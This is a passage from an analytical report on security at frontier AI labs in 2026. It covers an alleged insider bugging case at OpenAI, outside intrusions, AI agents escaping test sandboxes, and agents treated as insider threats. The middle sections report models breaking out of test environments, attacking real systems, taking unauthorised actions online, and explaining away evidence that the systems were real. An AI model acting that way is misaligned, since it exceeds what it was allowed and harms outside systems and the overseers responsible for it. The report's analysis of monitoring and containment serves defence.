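The case against an OpenAI engineer is at a much earlier stage, and its allegations are unproved. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a small audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Investigators believe it had been there for about two days, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Federal agents arrested the engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and alleged that security staff had found a second, similar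 device in his bag. His lawyer denied any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). By mid-October, the authorities had not publicly established that the Saudi government was involved or that any information had reached a foreign government.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he could still have learned a lot, because people discussed sensitive research, unreleased products and government business in the room. Prosecutors say he was not authorised to enter it. Controls on the weights file don't protect conversations, and soundproofing wouldn't stop a recorder inside the room. Regular searches and strict control of who can enter would help more.

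OpenAI had been restricting staff access to information for about two years. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times story describes a policy of "tenting" sensitive projects. Staff working on one model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers without an internet connection and required fingerprint scans for some rooms.

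A court filing described by NDTV suggests that such measures leave a gap. It alleges that the engineer used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out who was likely to meet its ministers. Even if each document was harmless by itself, a search tool that can quickly combine many of them lets an insider learn things that no single access rule was meant to protect.

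Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised that the recorder was found. Staff had warned OpenAI's leaders for years about loose access to information, and failing to act on such warnings comes close to accepting the risk. But the reported complaints were mostly about code and research documents, so they don't show that anyone had considered a recorder in a meeting room. OpenAI fired the engineer and referred the case to the FBI.

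### Intruders from outside

Outsiders have also reached internal systems at both companies. In 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels (workplace chat groups) open to the whole company. Later that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members, warning that China could infiltrate the company.

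In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. RAND describes an OC3 operation as having ten professionals, so this team was much smaller. The break-in suggests that attackers weaker than OC3 could reach some of OpenAI's know-how. It does not prove that the company's weights were protected below SL3, because OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain them. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

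In late October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user account records. That statement neither confirms nor rules out access to the Slack channels. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters.

A company has to let its staff talk and share code, so research normally involves some exposure of this kind. It remains an open question how many people an attacker with one stolen account should be able to learn from. The risk of leaving that number high may be growing. In September, Anthropic warned that AI tools now let lone hackers mount attacks that previously required a state-backed group, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian news report. If so, a company that accepted the risk from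 OC4 attackers may now face similar attacks from people with far less money.

### Agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked or gained access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each case, the testers had relied on an assumption about what would contain the agent.

| Case | Assumption | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
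| OpenAI, July 2026 | The models could not get out of a sealed test environment | They got out through a flaw that nobody had known about and attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | An outside company's test environment had no internet connection | The environment did have a connection, and in three incidents models gained access to real systems |
| UK AI Security Institute, disclosed 4 August | A model with permission to use the internet would stay within its task | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet |

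OpenAI's incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that the company called "even more capable", according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). In the other two cases, the testers deliberately accepted risk by turning off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because a test with them on wouldn't reveal the model's full ability.

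The reliance on a single barrier looks less deliberate. Anthropic wrote that the July incidents had shown it was depending largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. Its company-wide security effort that spring had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For most evaluations, Anthropic only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The contractor platforms had been overlooked in much the same way. OpenAI's executives had more warning, because the two employees had written to them about weak monitoring of tests.

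A company is also more likely to overlook a risk that has no rating. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) found that offensive cyber capability accounted for more of the changes in Anthropic's August risk report than anything else. It affected the rating for misaligned models, the monitoring of agents, the protection of weights and the rules for keeping data. But the Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for this capability, so executives had no limit to compare it with.

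### What the companies changed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, and some of it had not resumed by the end of August. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic built a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used several configuration errors, but none of these had led to a compromise of outside systems.

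Organisations that test unreleased Anthropic models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before starting the real test.
- Make sure the task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task often look for a solution elsewhere.
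- Tell the model which targets and actions are off limits, as instructions and not as descriptions of the environment.
- Monitor the model throughout and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

Extra layers matter because evaluators repeat these tests many times. Suppose that a single barrier fails in one run in 1,000. Over 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

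If a live monitor misses one escape in 100, an uncontrolled escape happens in only one run in 100,000, and the chance over 5,000 runs falls to

1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but one wrong setting can affect every run. Checking the environment beforehand may therefore prevent more escapes than calculated.

Some exposure remained under the new practices. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing similar rules for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, who also use the model without cyber safeguards.

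On 30 November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying a model's public release and limiting employees' use of it while it strengthened the safeguards. Mathur, however, described a six-week delay to the start of training rather than to the model's release. Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January. He also planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to help train later ones.

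Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators may notice gaps that the company has missed, including unexamined assumptions like the one that led to the July incidents. Their accounts need the same protection as employees' accounts, because a thief could steal or misuse them.

### Agents with staff accounts

Developers increasingly let AI agents write code, run experiments and use internal tools, with permissions like those of employees. Under the EU code, a model that tries to copy itself out of the company already counts as an insider, but several assumptions behind ordinary insider assessments don't hold for agents.

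A human workforce changes slowly. The invented risk register entry above reopens if more than 60 people can request access to the weights. If each of those 60 engineers starts 25 agents with their own permissions, there are

60 × 25 = 1,500

more users with access, and the number of people hasn't changed. During its spring security work, Anthropic reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. That is a better measure than a headcount.

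Agents can also share the same fault. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would help steal the weights, and every request needs approval from a colleague chosen at random. The chance that both people are willing is

0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million.

Suppose the requester and the approver are both copies of a model that misbehaves in one situation out of 1,000. If the same situation triggers the fault in both copies, the chance that both misbehave is still one in 1,000. Using a second copy as the approver then adds almost no protection, although a person or a different model might protect more.

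None of the signs that companies look for in employees who may become a threat, such as money trouble or contact with a foreign recruiter, preceded the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's early findings were that its models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. An agent can therefore cause a breach while trying to do its job. Vetting and the threat of prison don't apply to it either.

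Late detection does more harm when theft is fast. Ding's uploads continued for almost a year, which gave Google many opportunities to notice them. An agent could read and send the same files in minutes, so someone who reviews its activity the next morning would only find out what it had already taken. Live monitoring and blocking connections therefore matter much more with agents.

People and agents can also cause harm together, which makes it hard to assess them separately. Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covers only threats caused largely by the model's own actions, and excludes those in which people intentionally do harm. If an engineer with access to the weights used an agent to steal a model, neither that report nor the ASL-3 standard would cover the theft. Outsiders could use agents in a similar way, and Anthropic lists the hijacking of models to attack its own systems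 among the risks it now faces.

In some respects, agents are easier to control than people, because a company can record everything an agent does, remove its access immediately, and put copies of it through the same test thousands of times. But the tests have to include the right situations. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

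### What the lack of known thefts can show

None of these incidents involved a known theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no confirmed, public case of deliberate weight theft up to December 2025. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that developers' defences work if a theft would be unlikely to become public.

Two hypothetical industries are each observed for ten developer-years. Thieves succeed in 2 per cent of developer-years in one industry and 30 per cent in the other.

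| Chance that the public learns of a theft | No known theft if security is strong | No known theft if security is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 4% |
| 10% | 98% | 74% |

If the public learns of nine thefts in ten, a clean record is good evidence of strong security, because it is about 19 times as likely with strong security as with weak security. If the public learns of only one in ten, a clean record is just 1.3 times as likely, which makes it weak evidence.

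The known incidents suggest that companies don't always notice a breach by themselves. Anthropic began the investigation that led to its July disclosure only after OpenAI reported its own incident. It learned from an outside tip that contractors were misusing an API key. Hacktron's researchers told OpenAI what they had found. But OpenAI's own staff found the recorder when they searched its conference room, within about two days if the investigators' estimate is right. The intrusions that become public are probably not typical, because security firms have good reasons to announce their successes, while spies want to stay hidden.

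Would-be thieves may also have less need to steal weights because they can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says it observed 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 that it attributes to Alibaba, and it accuses the Chinese company of using them to copy Claude's abilities, according to Qubit. Distillation produces only an imitation, but it avoids the risk of breaking into a data centre. Theft may become more attractive as developers block distillation, so the record from years when copying was easy is a poor guide to later years.

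Companies may also keep quiet about a theft they have discovered. Disclosure could alarm customers and investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public in 2026. The reporting rules in California and the EU would not necessarily make such a theft public.
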